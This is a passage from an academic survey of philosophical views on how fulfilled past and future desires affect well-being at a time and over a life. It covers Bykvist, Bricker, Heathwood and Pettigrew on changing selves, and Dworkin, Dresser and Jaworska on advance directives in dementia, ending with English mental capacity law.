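Other philosophers defend views much like the two that Bykvist rejects. H. E. Baber holds that a fulfilled desire benefits a person when its object obtains, as on the object version. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, argues that this has absurd results. If he wants people to visit Mars and they do so in 2400, the view implies that things will be going well for him then, centuries after his death. Baber accepts this kind of result, holding that if a journal accepts an author's paper after her death, she benefits at the moment of the decision. The view also handles abandoned desires badly, since, as Bradley points out, it makes little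 sense to say that your life is going well now because you are getting things you no longer care about. *Past Desires and Well-being*, the summary of an Oxford talk, makes the stronger claim that desire theorists must reject Baber's position on such desires.

Dorsey and Donald Bruckner hold that a satisfied desire benefits you at the time you have the desire, as on the attitude version. Dorsey's reason is that a thing should benefit you only when you care about it. Bruckner reaches the view in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* by comparing two cases. Olivia wants all day to work all day, and she does. She seems to be getting what she wants in the morning, though this depends on what she does in the afternoon. Paul wants all day to submit a paper by six, and he does. Bruckner thinks Paul's morning also goes better because he submits the paper.

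Bradley answers that in the morning Olivia is already getting what she wants and Paul is not. The gap is wider for abandoned wishes, because when the boy is fifteen, the writing he will do at forty hasn't begun in any sense. Bradley gives the example of a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Nobody would say that this gave her a wonderful childhood.

Lin's view places the benefit at whichever of the two times is later, which avoids this result. But as the birthday party example showed, it still implies that people benefit from getting things they have stopped wanting.

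Bradley concludes that a desire theorist should either adopt the concurrence requirement or count only desires about the present and the past, with the benefit coming while the person has the desire. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, defends the second option with a pair of cases. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty. At twenty-one, Gary wants to live in Japan. By thirty he has lost interest, though he doesn't mind the idea, and his company posts him there for two years. Choo thinks this does Gary no good, even if at twenty-one he wanted it regardless of how he would later feel. Choo admits that not everyone he asked shared both reactions.

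Choo also has an argument that doesn't depend on such reactions. Gary can't benefit at twenty-one because he hasn't yet got what he wants, and he can't benefit at thirty because he no longer wants it. No other time is a better candidate, so Choo concludes that he doesn't benefit.

The table shows what these views imply about the poet, whose wish was about the future, and Helen, whose wish is about the past.

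| View | The boy's lost wish to write at forty | Helen's wish at fifty to have sung well at university |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsey, Bruckner | He benefits in boyhood | She benefits at fifty |
| Baber | He benefits at forty | She benefits at university |
| Lin | He benefits at forty | She benefits at fifty |
| Heathwood (concurrence) | No benefit | No benefit |
| Choo | No benefit | She benefits at fifty |
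| Bykvist | His life benefits, but no period does | Her life benefits, but no period does |

Dorsey objects to the concurrence requirement on general grounds. Desire theorists accept that events far away can be good or bad for a person, so he asks why distance in time should matter when distance in space does not. Bradley replies that we ask how well off people are now, but never how well off they are here. Choo thinks this is irrelevant. If he were in Singapore while his wife, an astronaut, was unfaithful to him on the Moon, this would be bad for him whether or not it makes sense to ask where it is bad for him. Likewise, he argues, whether a past or future event can benefit someone is a separate question from when the benefit comes.

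This seems correct, but it weakens Choo's own argument about Gary. If a fulfilled wish can make a life better without making any particular time better, then ruling out each time in turn doesn't show that Gary gains nothing. Choo considers this possibility and finds it odd, because the wish and its object both occur at particular times.

Bradley raises another difficulty for the concurrence requirement, using the example of a baseball fan who wants the Yankees to win the World Series. They win in October, but the fan is stranded in Antarctica and doesn't know what month it is. On the concurrence view, he benefits in October but not in September or November. Bradley thinks the month shouldn't matter, and suspects that enjoyment, rather than getting what they want, is what is good for people at a time.

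Diagonalism avoids the difficulty if we treat the autumn as one period, but not if we treat each month as its own period. Bykvist leaves open how to divide a life. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, a reply to Bykvist, Moreno (2025) lets a period last as long as the person's relevant values do. The fan's autumn is then a single period, and a wish that the person later abandons always belongs to a different period from the one in which it comes true.

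### Being well off during a period and having a good period

Moreno rejects diagonalism because she thinks talk about well-being at a time mixes two questions. Suppose someone gives you a watch and a ring when you are young, and you keep both all your life. When young, you value the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When old, you value the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. The first question is how well off the two gifts make you in youth, and the answer is 10 − 5 = 5. The second is how good the watch is for you over your life, and the answer is 10 − 3 = 7.

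A period of life is both a time at which you have attitudes and a thing you have attitudes about, so it is easy to confuse how well off you are during a period with how good that period is for you. Moreno measures the first by adding along the period's row and the second by adding down its column. Both methods give the same total for a whole life, which is 9 for the watch and the ring. The rows show when a friend is worst off, which is useful if you want to comfort her then. If you are deciding whether a life would be better with an extra period in it, the column for that period gives the answer.

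Moreno thinks diagonalism looks right because we misread the numbers off the diagonal. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. She would hate to go without grapes now, but she probably doesn't care whether her older self eats any. Each self has an attitude only about its own time, so the two don't disagree and only the diagonal matters. They would conflict only if the young woman objected now to what she will be doing at seventy. This is a useful test for filling in a matrix, and Nagel's young adventurer might well fail it, since he may hate the thought of a quiet life only because he imagines living it at twenty.

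Moreno argues that we have no good reason to leave out the conflict where it is real. He accepts that the woman who disliked her youth but looked forward to better things was equally well off in both periods, and imagines her saying in youth that hope made life worth living. But hope is different from the fulfilment of a wish. Hope would have consoled her just as much if the future had turned out badly, and a good future she didn't expect would not have consoled her at all. If hope made her youth more bearable, she presumably disliked it less, and the number on the diagonal should already reflect that. Bykvist similarly suggests that people who are now pleased by something in their past may care about the pleasure they are now feeling, and that is a synchronic attitude.

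Moreno also gives abandoned wishes full weight. If the poet writes at forty, Moreno enters the strength of his boyhood wish in the row for his boyhood and the column for his forties, and it raises the total for his life as much as an equally strong present wish would. Parfit thought most of us would find that hard to believe. Moreno allows that we may need to consider other factors when making decisions, such as how far we identify with the values we hold at other times.

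### Wishes that count only toward the whole life

Bykvist doesn't want to ignore diachronic attitudes either. If only the numbers on the diagonal counted toward lifetime well-being, it wouldn't matter whether a life unfolded as the person wanted. But people want things to happen in a certain order. Bykvist would rather have a relationship that starts poorly and ends well than the reverse, and most projects and plans also depend on doing things in the right order. He gives three cases in which he thinks an attitude to another time should count for something.

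Bykvist takes a case from David Velleman in which you grow up in adversity and wish for a fulfilling future, which you get. Both rows are −1, 2. Adding along the top row would give your childhood a score of 1, as though the happy future had made it a good childhood. Bykvist finds this implausible, since you were not yet living the fulfilling life. But he still thinks that getting the life you always wanted should make your life as a whole better.

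In the second case, you finish your life's great work and immediately fall into a coma. Your manuscript is published while you have no attitudes. The top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is blank. On the object version, the coma is the better period for you, by 2 to 1, because it contains the publication you wanted. That can't be right, but Bykvist thinks it would also be wrong to say the publication adds nothing to your life.

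In the third case, an artist has everything she could want but can't value her life because of depression. When she is older, she appreciates what she achieved. The matrix rows are −1, 1 and 1, 1. The object version raises the score of her depressed years to 0. Bykvist denies that her later appreciation makes those years any less bad, though he thinks it makes her life better. The example fits awkwardly with his assumption that all the attitudes in a matrix are equally rational and autonomous, since some people would discount what she felt while depressed.

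Bykvist's solution relies on the satisfaction version. Fulfilled synchronic attitudes make a period good, and so make the life good. Fulfilled diachronic attitudes give the life a better overall structure, which benefits the person without benefiting her at any particular time. Bradley (2021) uses the name "Basics First" for views on which well-being at a time and over a lifetime are both built from something more fundamental, and Bykvist's view seems to be of this kind.

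Bykvist leaves open whether the benefit of a better structure has no location in time or is spread over the time of the wish and the time of its object. Choo objects to the second option, arguing that someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match did not enjoy herself over both halves taken together, and that someone who wanted a thing only at fifteen did not want it at fifteen and forty taken together. But this objection matters only if a person must want a thing at the time she benefits from it, and Bykvist needs that condition only for benefits that make a period good. He can also explain why some benefits have no date, since a life can get better as it goes on without any single year containing the improvement.

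A life could then be excellent without containing a good period. Suppose a person's rows are 0, 10 and 10, 0. She is indifferent to her present life in both youth and old age, but in youth she values her future and in old age she treasures her past. Both periods score 0, yet her fulfilled diachronic attitudes might make her life as a whole very good. Bradley notes that a concurrence view of well-being at a time has this kind of result, and that a theorist can avoid it by holding, as Heathwood does, that desires which never coincide with their objects do a person no good. But then the writer in the coma gains nothing from her publication.

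None of Bykvist's three cases involves an abandoned wish. The child raised in adversity still wants the fulfilling life when it comes. The writer never gives up her wish to publish, and she worked for it, which Kauppinen would count in its favour. The artist gains an attitude instead of losing one. We could agree with Bykvist about all three people and still think, with Choo, that Gary does not benefit from living in Japan. But Bykvist's general claim also covers Gary, as long as his wish was not conditional on his continuing to have it.

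How much difference this makes depends on how much weight diachronic attitudes have, which Bykvist does not settle. Suppose the boy favours writing at forty to degree 6 and is neutral about everything else he might do then. At forty he is neutral about writing and favours gardening to degree 3. Assume his attitudes would be the same whichever he did, because choices that change what a person wants raise a further problem. If we give diachronic attitudes a weight of *w* and add, writing is worth 0 + 6*w* to his life and gardening is worth 3. Writing is better for his life as a whole if *w* is more than one half, although gardening would make his forties better.

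Bykvist suggests four things that might affect the weight: how long the person had the attitude, how she came to have it, how closely she is connected psychologically to herself at the other time, and how valuable its object is. He doesn't say how to combine them, and in the poet's case they seem to conflict. The boy wanted to be a poet for seventeen years, and poetry is worth caring about, but the man of forty may have little in common with him. A weak psychological connection might justify giving an old wish less weight without appealing to the fact that it is past. It would then also reduce the weight of what the man wants now for his life at eighty, if he will have changed as much by then.

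## Choices that decide what a person will later want

When we compared writing with gardening, we assumed that the man's attitudes would be the same whichever he did. But many choices, such as having a child or moving abroad, change what a person cares about. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what prudence recommends when our actions will shape our preferences. Suppose you are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you marry you would rather be single, and if you stay single you would rather be married.

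If you know that you will later prefer whichever option you didn't take, you can't choose the one you will later endorse. Finding out more won't help, because you already know how you would feel either way.

### How you feel about a life while you are leading it

Bykvist judges each life by how you would feel about it while leading it. What you would think of it while leading a different life has no bearing on what is prudent. The invented numbers in this example mean what they did for diagonalism, but the two rows are lives you could lead instead of periods of one life.

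| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | 5 | 9 |
| If you stay single | 4 | 3 |

In each row you prefer the life you don't have. Under Bykvist's rule, you should marry, because you would favour married life to degree 5 while married and single life only to degree 3 while single. Once married, you will favour single life to degree 9. But this wistfulness is a poor guide to what you missed, because you would have favoured single life only to degree 3 if you had stayed single.

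One could instead add up the opinions of both possible versions of you. Married life would get 5 from your married self and 4 from your single self, for a total of 9. Single life would get 9 and 3, for a total of 12, so you should stay single. Bricker considers a theory of this kind and rejects it, because for every mistake you might have made, there is a possible self who made it. He asks why you should care what such people would think of your life. One could also try to minimise regret, which again favours staying single. If you married, you would rate the other life 4 points above your own, and if you stayed single, only 1 point above. But your regret would be smaller only because you would have a low opinion of both lives, including your own.

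Bykvist also rejects a Dominance view, which favours an option that you would prefer whichever you chose. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, describes the example Bykvist uses against it. A man would prefer being married to being single whichever he chose, but he would hate his life if he married and love it if he stayed single. Perhaps the married man would rate married life at −5 and single life at −8, while the single man would rate single life at 5 and married life at 8. Bykvist thinks it is obvious that the prudent choice is to stay single.

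This case is also a problem for the many desire theorists who hold both that a person's preferences determine what is better for him and that his desires determine what is good for him. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that accepting both principles threatens incoherence, and he returned to the subject in 2010 in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* The man prefers marriage in both lives, so marriage should be better for him. Yet he would hate the married life and love the single one, so the married life should be bad for him and the single life good, and a bad life can't be better for him than a good one. Ranking the two lives by how he feels about each while he leads it gives −5 for the married life and 5 for the single one. This removes the conflict, but his preference for marriage then has no effect on which life is better.

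McKerlie accepts Bykvist's solution in its broadest form, on which prudence requires you to create the future self with the higher level of well-being. He suggests, though, that Bykvist's verdict on the single man might come from a belief that comparative preferences have no weight against "one-place" desires, which are attitudes to one life on its own. But one can give comparative preferences some weight and still agree with Bykvist about this man. If having the life he prefers added *c* to his well-being and missing it subtracted *c*, his well-being would be −5 + *c* if he married and 5 − *c* if he stayed single. Marriage would then be better for him only if *c* were greater than 5.

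The weight matters more in the original marriage case. Suppose we subtract from the value of each life some fraction of the gap between it and the life you would rather have. Married life starts at 5 and has a gap of 4, while single life starts at 3 and has a gap of 1, so the two are equal when the fraction is two-thirds. But this could count the same loss twice, because a married woman who longs to be single probably enjoys her marriage less for that reason, and the 5 should already reflect this.

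### An evening with *King Lear* or at a party

Parfit describes a happier version of the problem, which Heathwood discusses in his guide. Parfit stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and all evening he is glad that he did. If he had gone to the party, he would have been glad all evening that he was there, so his gladness doesn't show that he chose the better evening.

If we judge both evenings by the desires he actually has, reading was better for him, since he read and was glad he did. By the same standard, the party would have been better if he had gone. Parfit objects that, on this approach, each alternative would have been better than the other. The same approach gives the opposite result in the marriage case, since whichever life you choose, the other would have been better for you.

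A defender could say that these verdicts never clash, because Parfit has only one evening and therefore only one set of actual desires. But then he can't use the standard while he is deciding. As Bricker points out about a similar theory of prudence, someone choosing between two lives can't consult the preferences he will actually have, because his choice will determine them.

We can instead judge each evening by the desires Parfit would have during it. That means judging the reading by how glad he would be while reading, and the party by how glad he would be at the party. Since he would be glad either way, we have to ask which evening he would like more. Eden Lin calls this approach Same World Subjectivism, and calls the approach based on actual desires Actual World Subjectivism. Parfit says that we should appeal both to the preferences he has and to those he would have had. Heathwood explains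 that each set of preferences applies only to the evening to which it belongs.

One of Bricker's arguments against using actual preferences involves a pill that would make a man the willing slave of a wicked master and give him a miserable life, but would also cause him always to prefer what happens to him to anything that might have happened. Suppose that after taking it he would rate his enslaved life at −10 and every alternative at −12, but that if he refused it he would rate his life at 20. By the preferences he has after taking the pill, he has chosen the best life available to him. But if we compare how he would rate each life while leading it, taking the pill leaves him 30 points worse off.

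The standard of actual desires also undervalues things a person hasn't tried. Heathwood gives an example in which he has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, which barely excites him. If he tried the new food, he would love it. The standard implies that his usual meal is better for him, which is hard to believe.

### The complacency pill

In another of Bricker's examples, a would-be philosopher has one job offer, in northeastern Wyoming. If he refuses, he will drive a taxi in New York City. He now thinks country life is about the worst he could choose, and he would still think so as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon come to prefer the country, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks it is prudent to move, and that how the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone there is irrelevant.

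Many people would probably agree, since it is common to dread a move and then be glad of it. But Bricker's theory also seems to have a much less attractive implication. He thinks a prudent person tries to get what he wants and, whenever possible, to make himself want what he gets. Suppose scientists discover a complacency pill that makes anyone who takes it completely satisfied with his life, whatever his circumstances. A man who finds this kind of contentment abhorrent would still find it abhorrent if he refused the pill, but his preferences would be better satisfied if he took it. Bricker's theory therefore seems to imply that he should take the pill, just as it implies that the philosopher should move to Wyoming.

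Bricker replies that he would doubt whether the contented person who resulted from taking the pill would be him. He thinks that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so taking the pill is like suicide. On that view, the theory recommends the pill only to someone whose possible futures are all so bleak that he would rather not exist.

He also suspects that a change can fall somewhere between death and survival. If so, a full theory would have to include degrees of personal identity. Suppose the man's ordinary life is worth 60 and his life after the pill is worth 100. If the person who lives the second life counts as him only to degree 0.5, we might value it at 50, and he should refuse the pill. At degree 0.7 it is worth 70, and he should take it. The degree would be very hard to measure. In the Wyoming case, the philosopher's attitudes also change extensively. If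 that change counts as a partial death, his later satisfaction should count for less than it did in Bricker's first verdict.

### The Brand-New Life

Heathwood describes a case in which Bricker's reply is harder to use. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, where you would have friends whose company you don't now want and a career that doesn't interest you. You would never see your present friends or family again. He would also give you a drug that gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Your present life is fine but leaves some desires unfulfilled, and the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would come to have. Heathwood makes the drug work slowly so that you would survive the changes even if survival requires psychological continuity.

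Hardly anyone attached to their friends and work would consider the offer of a new life. A theorist who judges every life by your actual desires can explain this, because the new life rates poorly by the desires you have now. But she must also say that the new life would have been worse for you if you refuse it and is better for you if you accept it. Heathwood finds this bizarre and possibly incoherent. He judges each life by the desires you would have in it, and concludes that the new life is better for you whatever you choose.

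This is hard to accept because it implies that most people who turned down the billionaire's offer would be giving up a better life, and that a friend who cared only about your good should hope you accept. It also implies that, as far as your own good is concerned, the people you love could be replaced by others to whom you would become equally attached. Ignoring desires produced by a drug may not avoid these implications, because the new city, friends and work might produce the same desires without one, as living in Wyoming did for the philosopher. A theorist who ignored those desires too would have to ignore much of what people ordinarily care about.

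Heathwood admits that he would also refuse the offer, and he denies that refusing it is irrational. He must therefore reject the Self-interest Theory, which he is glad to do, but he leaves open what makes the refusal rational.

You seem to have a reason to stay if your family would miss you, but that reason doesn't apply to a solitary person who simply loves her work. If your present attachments give you reasons even when acting on them makes your life go worse, a theorist has to explain why a wish to spend everything now doesn't give someone an equally good reason to neglect her old age. She could say that some desires, such as love for particular people, give us special reasons, but she would then need to explain which desires do.

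One could also deny that the new life is better without returning to actual desires. By the time you take the drug, you will have spent years disliking the idea of such a life, and those years are as much a part of the new life as the contented years that follow. Bricker counts them, because he measures how well a life satisfies someone by averaging her attitudes to it over all the years she lives. Suppose you have been an adult for twenty years and have forty left. You would rate your old life at 6 throughout. You would rate the new one at −10 for the twenty years before the drug and, for simplicity, at 10 for all forty years after it. The new life then scores (20 × −10 + 40 × 10) ÷ 60, or about 3.3, so you do better to refuse. For someone with two adult years behind her and sixty ahead, the new life would score about 9.4, so she would do better to accept.

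Heathwood can't count the aversions from these earlier years, because the concurrence requirement excludes an aversion that ends before its object arrives. Anyone who does count them has to say that a dislike you will lose can make a contented life worse for you. This is much like saying that a wish for rock music that you no longer have can make a party better for you.

Bricker averages the yearly ratings instead of adding them because of a different kind of case. A man with an incurable cancer can live one more year while his mind and body deteriorate, or end his life now. He has always thought such a year would have no value, and he would go on thinking so. Suppose he rates the longer life at 100 in each of its 51 years and the shorter life at 101 in each of its 50 years. Adding gives 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter one, although he prefers the shorter one throughout.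 Averaging gives 100 and 101, which matches his preference.

### Giving weights to past, present and future selves

Bricker's average treats every moment of a life as equally important. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, lets the weights vary. He struggled for more than ten years with whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, but he has seen some people come to value time with their child more after becoming parents. If the same might happen to him, it is unclear which of his values should guide his decision.

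One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions, and the conservation job would suit her. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it allows much less independence. But people often take on the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

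Pettigrew treats Aneri as a group of selves, one for each time in her life, and combines their judgements as a committee might combine those of its members. Each self assigns a utility to every outcome, which is a number showing how much that self values it. For each outcome, we multiply each self's utility by that self's weight and add the results. We then multiply this total by the probability of the outcome and add up the outcomes. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

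V(*a*) = Σₛ Pₐ(*s*) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uᵃₛ,ᵢ(*s*)

Here *s* is a way the world might be, Pₐ(*s*) is its probability if she chooses *a*, and *i* numbers her selves. Uᵃₛ,ᵢ is the utility function self *i* would have if she chose *a* and the world were *s*, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight of that self. Because the formula uses the utilities she would have if she chose *a*, it assigns each life a value based on what she values in that life, though not always at the time of the experiences concerned.

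Pettigrew describes Aneri's case without figures, so the numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Probability if she chooses it | Present self's utility | Later self's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Police officer, values change | 90% | 4 | 12 |
| Police officer, values stay the same | 10% | 4 | 4 |

If her present and later selves have equal weight, conservation scores 10. Police work scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 if her values change and 4 if they don't, so its expected score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, and she should choose conservation. If only her later self counts, police work scores 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2, and she should join the police. The two jobs score the same when her present self has a weight of one-sixth.

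If each year gets equal weight, as in Bricker's average, the answer depends on Aneri's age. If she has held her present values for ten years and has sixty years ahead, those values get one-seventh of the weight, and she should join the police. If she has held them for thirty years and has thirty ahead, they get half the weight, and she should work in conservation. It seems reasonable for someone with settled values to be slower to take a job that would change them, but equal weighting has this effect only because of how many years she has held her values and how many she has left.

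Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why one might give the present self some weight. Deborah wants a child, but she has a virus, and a child conceived now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. There is no such risk if she waits three months, so she now much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had him to having had any other. Suppose she would be equally glad of either child. Her later attitudes then favour neither choice, so giving her present values any weight favours waiting. She also has to think about the child, whose interests don't depend on what she comes to want.

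### What a person owes her earlier selves

Blandine, another of Pettigrew's examples, wanted for years to play in a band and explore human emotions through music. She has recently lost this desire completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew calls the corresponding rule for his weights the Irrelevance of Past Values. Under this rule, past selves always have a weight of zero. To refute it, he needs only one case in which a person may give some weight to a value she has abandoned.

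Bill, a lifelong atheist, has valued facing death without the comfort of religion, but as he dies he becomes terrified and wants a priest. If we think he should not send for one, we might explain this by giving weight to his past values. Pettigrew doubts this explanation because he thinks Bill still holds his atheist values and terror tempts him to act against them, so his present values already count against calling the priest. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist whom Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves to convert some days before a fatal car accident. We are much more inclined to let her have a priest, because her values have really changed.

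Bricker describes a dying man who seems to have genuinely changed his mind. All his life, the man has wanted to produce a masterpiece and become famous after his death. He finishes the work and then falls fatally ill. At the last moment, he decides, calmly and seriously, that he doesn't care about posthumous fame. If he doesn't send the manuscript to a publisher, nobody will ever find it. In his youth, he would have refused to leave this decision to a later self with different values, so his wish for fame was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Bricker's theory requires the man to take that wish into account. But Bricker acknowledges another conception of prudence, on which only present and future preferences count and the man should not publish.

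Pettigrew's own argument relies on sacrifice. Roshni's grandmother, who has died, worked long hours in a hard job to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. If she went partly for that reason, Pettigrew thinks, we would not say she had made a mistake. He thinks Blandine may take her earlier selves into account in the same way. They gave up time with friends to practise their instruments and to study, so that she would have other skills to live on, and that work earned her the place to study physics.

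Giving those earlier selves a little weight would rarely change her decision. Suppose that they value the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present and future selves value the band at 3 and physics at 9. If the earlier selves get a total weight of *p* and the others get the rest, the band scores 3 + 7*p* and physics scores 9 − 7*p*. The band wins only if *p* is more than three-sevenths. If *p* is one-tenth, physics wins by 8.3 to 3.7. Roshni's grandmother could make a difference because Roshni was almost undecided.

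Pettigrew also argues for what he calls the Beneficiary Principle, that a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices of her past selves must give some weight to what they wanted. He compares this with H. L. A. Hart's and John Rawls's principles about cooperation, on which people who benefit when others restrict their own freedom should accept similar restrictions, for example by paying taxes. The Beneficiary Principle does not cover unjust benefits. If parents make sacrifices to send their daughter to an expensive school, and she succeeds only because her society rewards the right accent and contacts, Pettigrew thinks she need not give their preferences any weight on that account.

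Robert Nozick objected to such principles by arguing that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew points out that Nozick mainly objects to forcing people to pay. Nobody is forcing Blandine to join a band, so that objection doesn't apply to her. But one may still doubt that she owes anything for a benefit she never asked for.

A more serious difficulty is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a group of selves at different times, each earlier self also kept its values for as long as it existed. He notes that people who have changed a lot sometimes say they were a different person then. But if the earlier selves are separate members of a group, her reason to join the band looks more like gratitude to someone else than prudence, much as Kauppinen objected to Dorsey.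 Even if Pettigrew is right that she may honour those years of practice, it doesn't follow that playing in the band would be good for her now.

### Psychological connectedness as a source of weights

Pettigrew proposes that a person should give more weight to the selves with whom her present self is more closely connected. He takes the idea from Parfit, who argued that psychological connectedness often matters more than whether two selves belong to the same person. Two selves are strongly connected when they share much of their mental lives, such as memories and beliefs. Pettigrew also counts two selves as connected when one benefits from the other's sacrifice, or when they have many values in common.

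A later Aneri who has become a police officer would share fewer values with her present self than one who works in conservation, so that later self should get less weight. With the numbers above, police work is the better choice only if the later self has more than five-sixths of the weight. If becoming a police officer would reduce that weight to 0.8, Aneri should choose conservation.

This lets us explain why people refuse the Brand-New Life without saying that it would kill them. The more a choice would change what you value, the less your later satisfaction counts. But this discount may also apply to changes you would welcome. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He knows this will happen if he spends time with his friend Gail. It would be odd if his later enjoyment counted for less because he will change, when he wants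 to change. His present wish can count in favour of spending time with her, but it then has to make up for the discount.

Weights that depend on connectedness can also make a person pay to undo an earlier decision. Fernando, in another of Pettigrew's examples, wants 10 per cent of his pension payments to go to charity after he retires, but he knows that he will later want to give that money to his children. Pettigrew's scheme is binding, but suppose that Fernando could join or leave it for £10 each time. If he gives little weight to his retired self, and his retired self gives little weight to him, he will pay to join and later pay to leave, spending £20 to end up where he started.

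Philosophers call someone exploitable if others can take his money in this way. Pettigrew, in defending weights for future selves, considers an objection that Arif Ahmed raised against Parfit and argues that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. Fernando's case gives this some support. If two friends each paid £10 to reverse the other's decision, we would not call either irrational. But the comparison is persuasive only if we already regard the young and the retired Fernando as rather like two people.

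Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, doubt that we can choose between a person's selves without first settling what makes her the same person over time, and they find no consensus among philosophers on that question. They consider several rules for deciding which self has authority, and find each of them arbitrary. Under majority rule, 51 of a person's 100 selves could outvote the rest even if those 51 were the impulsive ones. If we go by her mature years instead, we have to say which years those are, and people disagree about when they saw their lives most clearly.

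Pettigrew's proposal doesn't need such a consensus, since it depends only on how strongly two selves are connected. But he still has to say how the different kinds of connection compare. Blandine remembers her years as a musician and owes her university place to them, but she shares few of the values she had then. Someone who goes mainly by shared values will give her earlier selves little weight and conclude that she should study physics. Someone who goes mainly by sacrifice might give them more than three-sevenths of the weight and conclude that she should join the band.

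## Earlier and later wishes in medicine and the law

Blandine can weigh her old ambition against her new one, but a relative, a doctor or a judge has to decide for someone with advanced dementia, often knowing that the person used to want something quite different. Some people try to settle the matter beforehand with an advance directive, a document that states what medical treatment they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide.

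### Margo and her directive

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student named Andrew Firlik used to visit. She seemed to read her mystery novel in random order and could not remember names. Firlik had expected such a life to be grim, but came to think her one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, should her doctors let her die?

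Dworkin thinks that people acting for a patient with dementia should follow her earlier directive. He had already pointed out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that we can consider her as she is now, or in the light of a whole life of which dementia is the last stage. What is best for her now may not make her life better overall. He treats her interest in comfort and her earlier interest in not being a burden as competing interests of one person, and anyone deciding for her has to resolve the conflict.

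Dworkin resolves this by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that experiential interests are interests in things we enjoy, such as a game of golf. Someone who doesn't enjoy golf isn't making a mistake, and their life is no worse for it. Critical interests are interests in things whose absence makes a person's life worse, and Dworkin thinks they generally matter more. An experiential interest resembles the desire to swim at moonrise, which nobody needs to fulfil once it has gone, while a critical interest is more like Parfit's wish to save Venice. Dworkin concludes that Margo still has critical interests although she can no longer think about them, and that her earlier judgement is the best guide to them.

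His other argument is that a competent person's right to run her own life includes the right to decide how others will treat her if she becomes demented, even if she later wants something different. He calls this precedent autonomy. Margo has not changed her mind as Blandine did, because she can no longer make the kind of decision that would replace her earlier one.

We can restate the argument about Margo's interests with Bykvist's grid. Suppose that before her illness Margo disfavoured a life with dementia to degree 6, and that she now favours her life to degree 4. Diagonalism implies that her years with dementia are good for her. If her earlier aversion also bears on her life as a whole, with a weight of *w*, these years add 4 − 6*w* to it, and they make it worse only if *w* is more than two-thirds. Dworkin would reject this calculation because he thinks people can be mistaken about their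 critical interests, however strongly they want something. But a desire theorist who wants to reach his conclusion about Margo's good has to give a great deal of weight to an attitude she no longer has.

Rebecca Dresser, an American professor of law and medical ethics, defended the interests of the present patient in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995. She doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes. She also thinks that people who write directives often know little about what dementia will be like. Once they are ill, they can't revise the directive to reflect what they learn. In a lecture that the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser* reports, she argued that decisions about life-sustaining treatment in dementia should not rest entirely with the patient, and that we have to accept that we "cannot exercise firm control over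 our later medical care".

Dresser's point about ignorance is strong when a directive comes from fear. Firlik's surprise at Margo's happiness suggests how badly a healthy person can misjudge her future. But some people know what they are refusing. A nurse who has cared for many contented patients with dementia may still hate the idea of becoming one, and more information would not change her mind.

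Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects Dworkin's premises that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that what matters is whether a patient can still value things. Valuing something, on her account, is more than wanting it. Someone who values a friendship thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, but she doesn't need to survey her whole life to think so. A patient who can't say what year it is may still insist on helping with research into her disease because she thinks it will spare other people. For Jaworska, that wish has the same kind of authority that Dworkin reserves for the patient's earlier wishes, although she may need help to act on it.

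This probably means that Dworkin's argument no longer covers many patients in the early and middle stages of dementia. It matters less for a patient who enjoys her days but no longer values anything in Jaworska's sense, because the choice is still between her earlier conviction and her present pleasure.

### Past and present wishes in English law

In England and Wales, judges and doctors decide cases like Margo's under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if she can't make a particular decision when she needs to, and anyone who then decides for her must act in her best interests. Section 4(6) requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, as far as he can reasonably find them out, and in particular any relevant written statement she made while she had capacity. He must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely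 to influence her, ask whether she is likely to regain capacity, and encourage her to take part in the decision as fully as she can.

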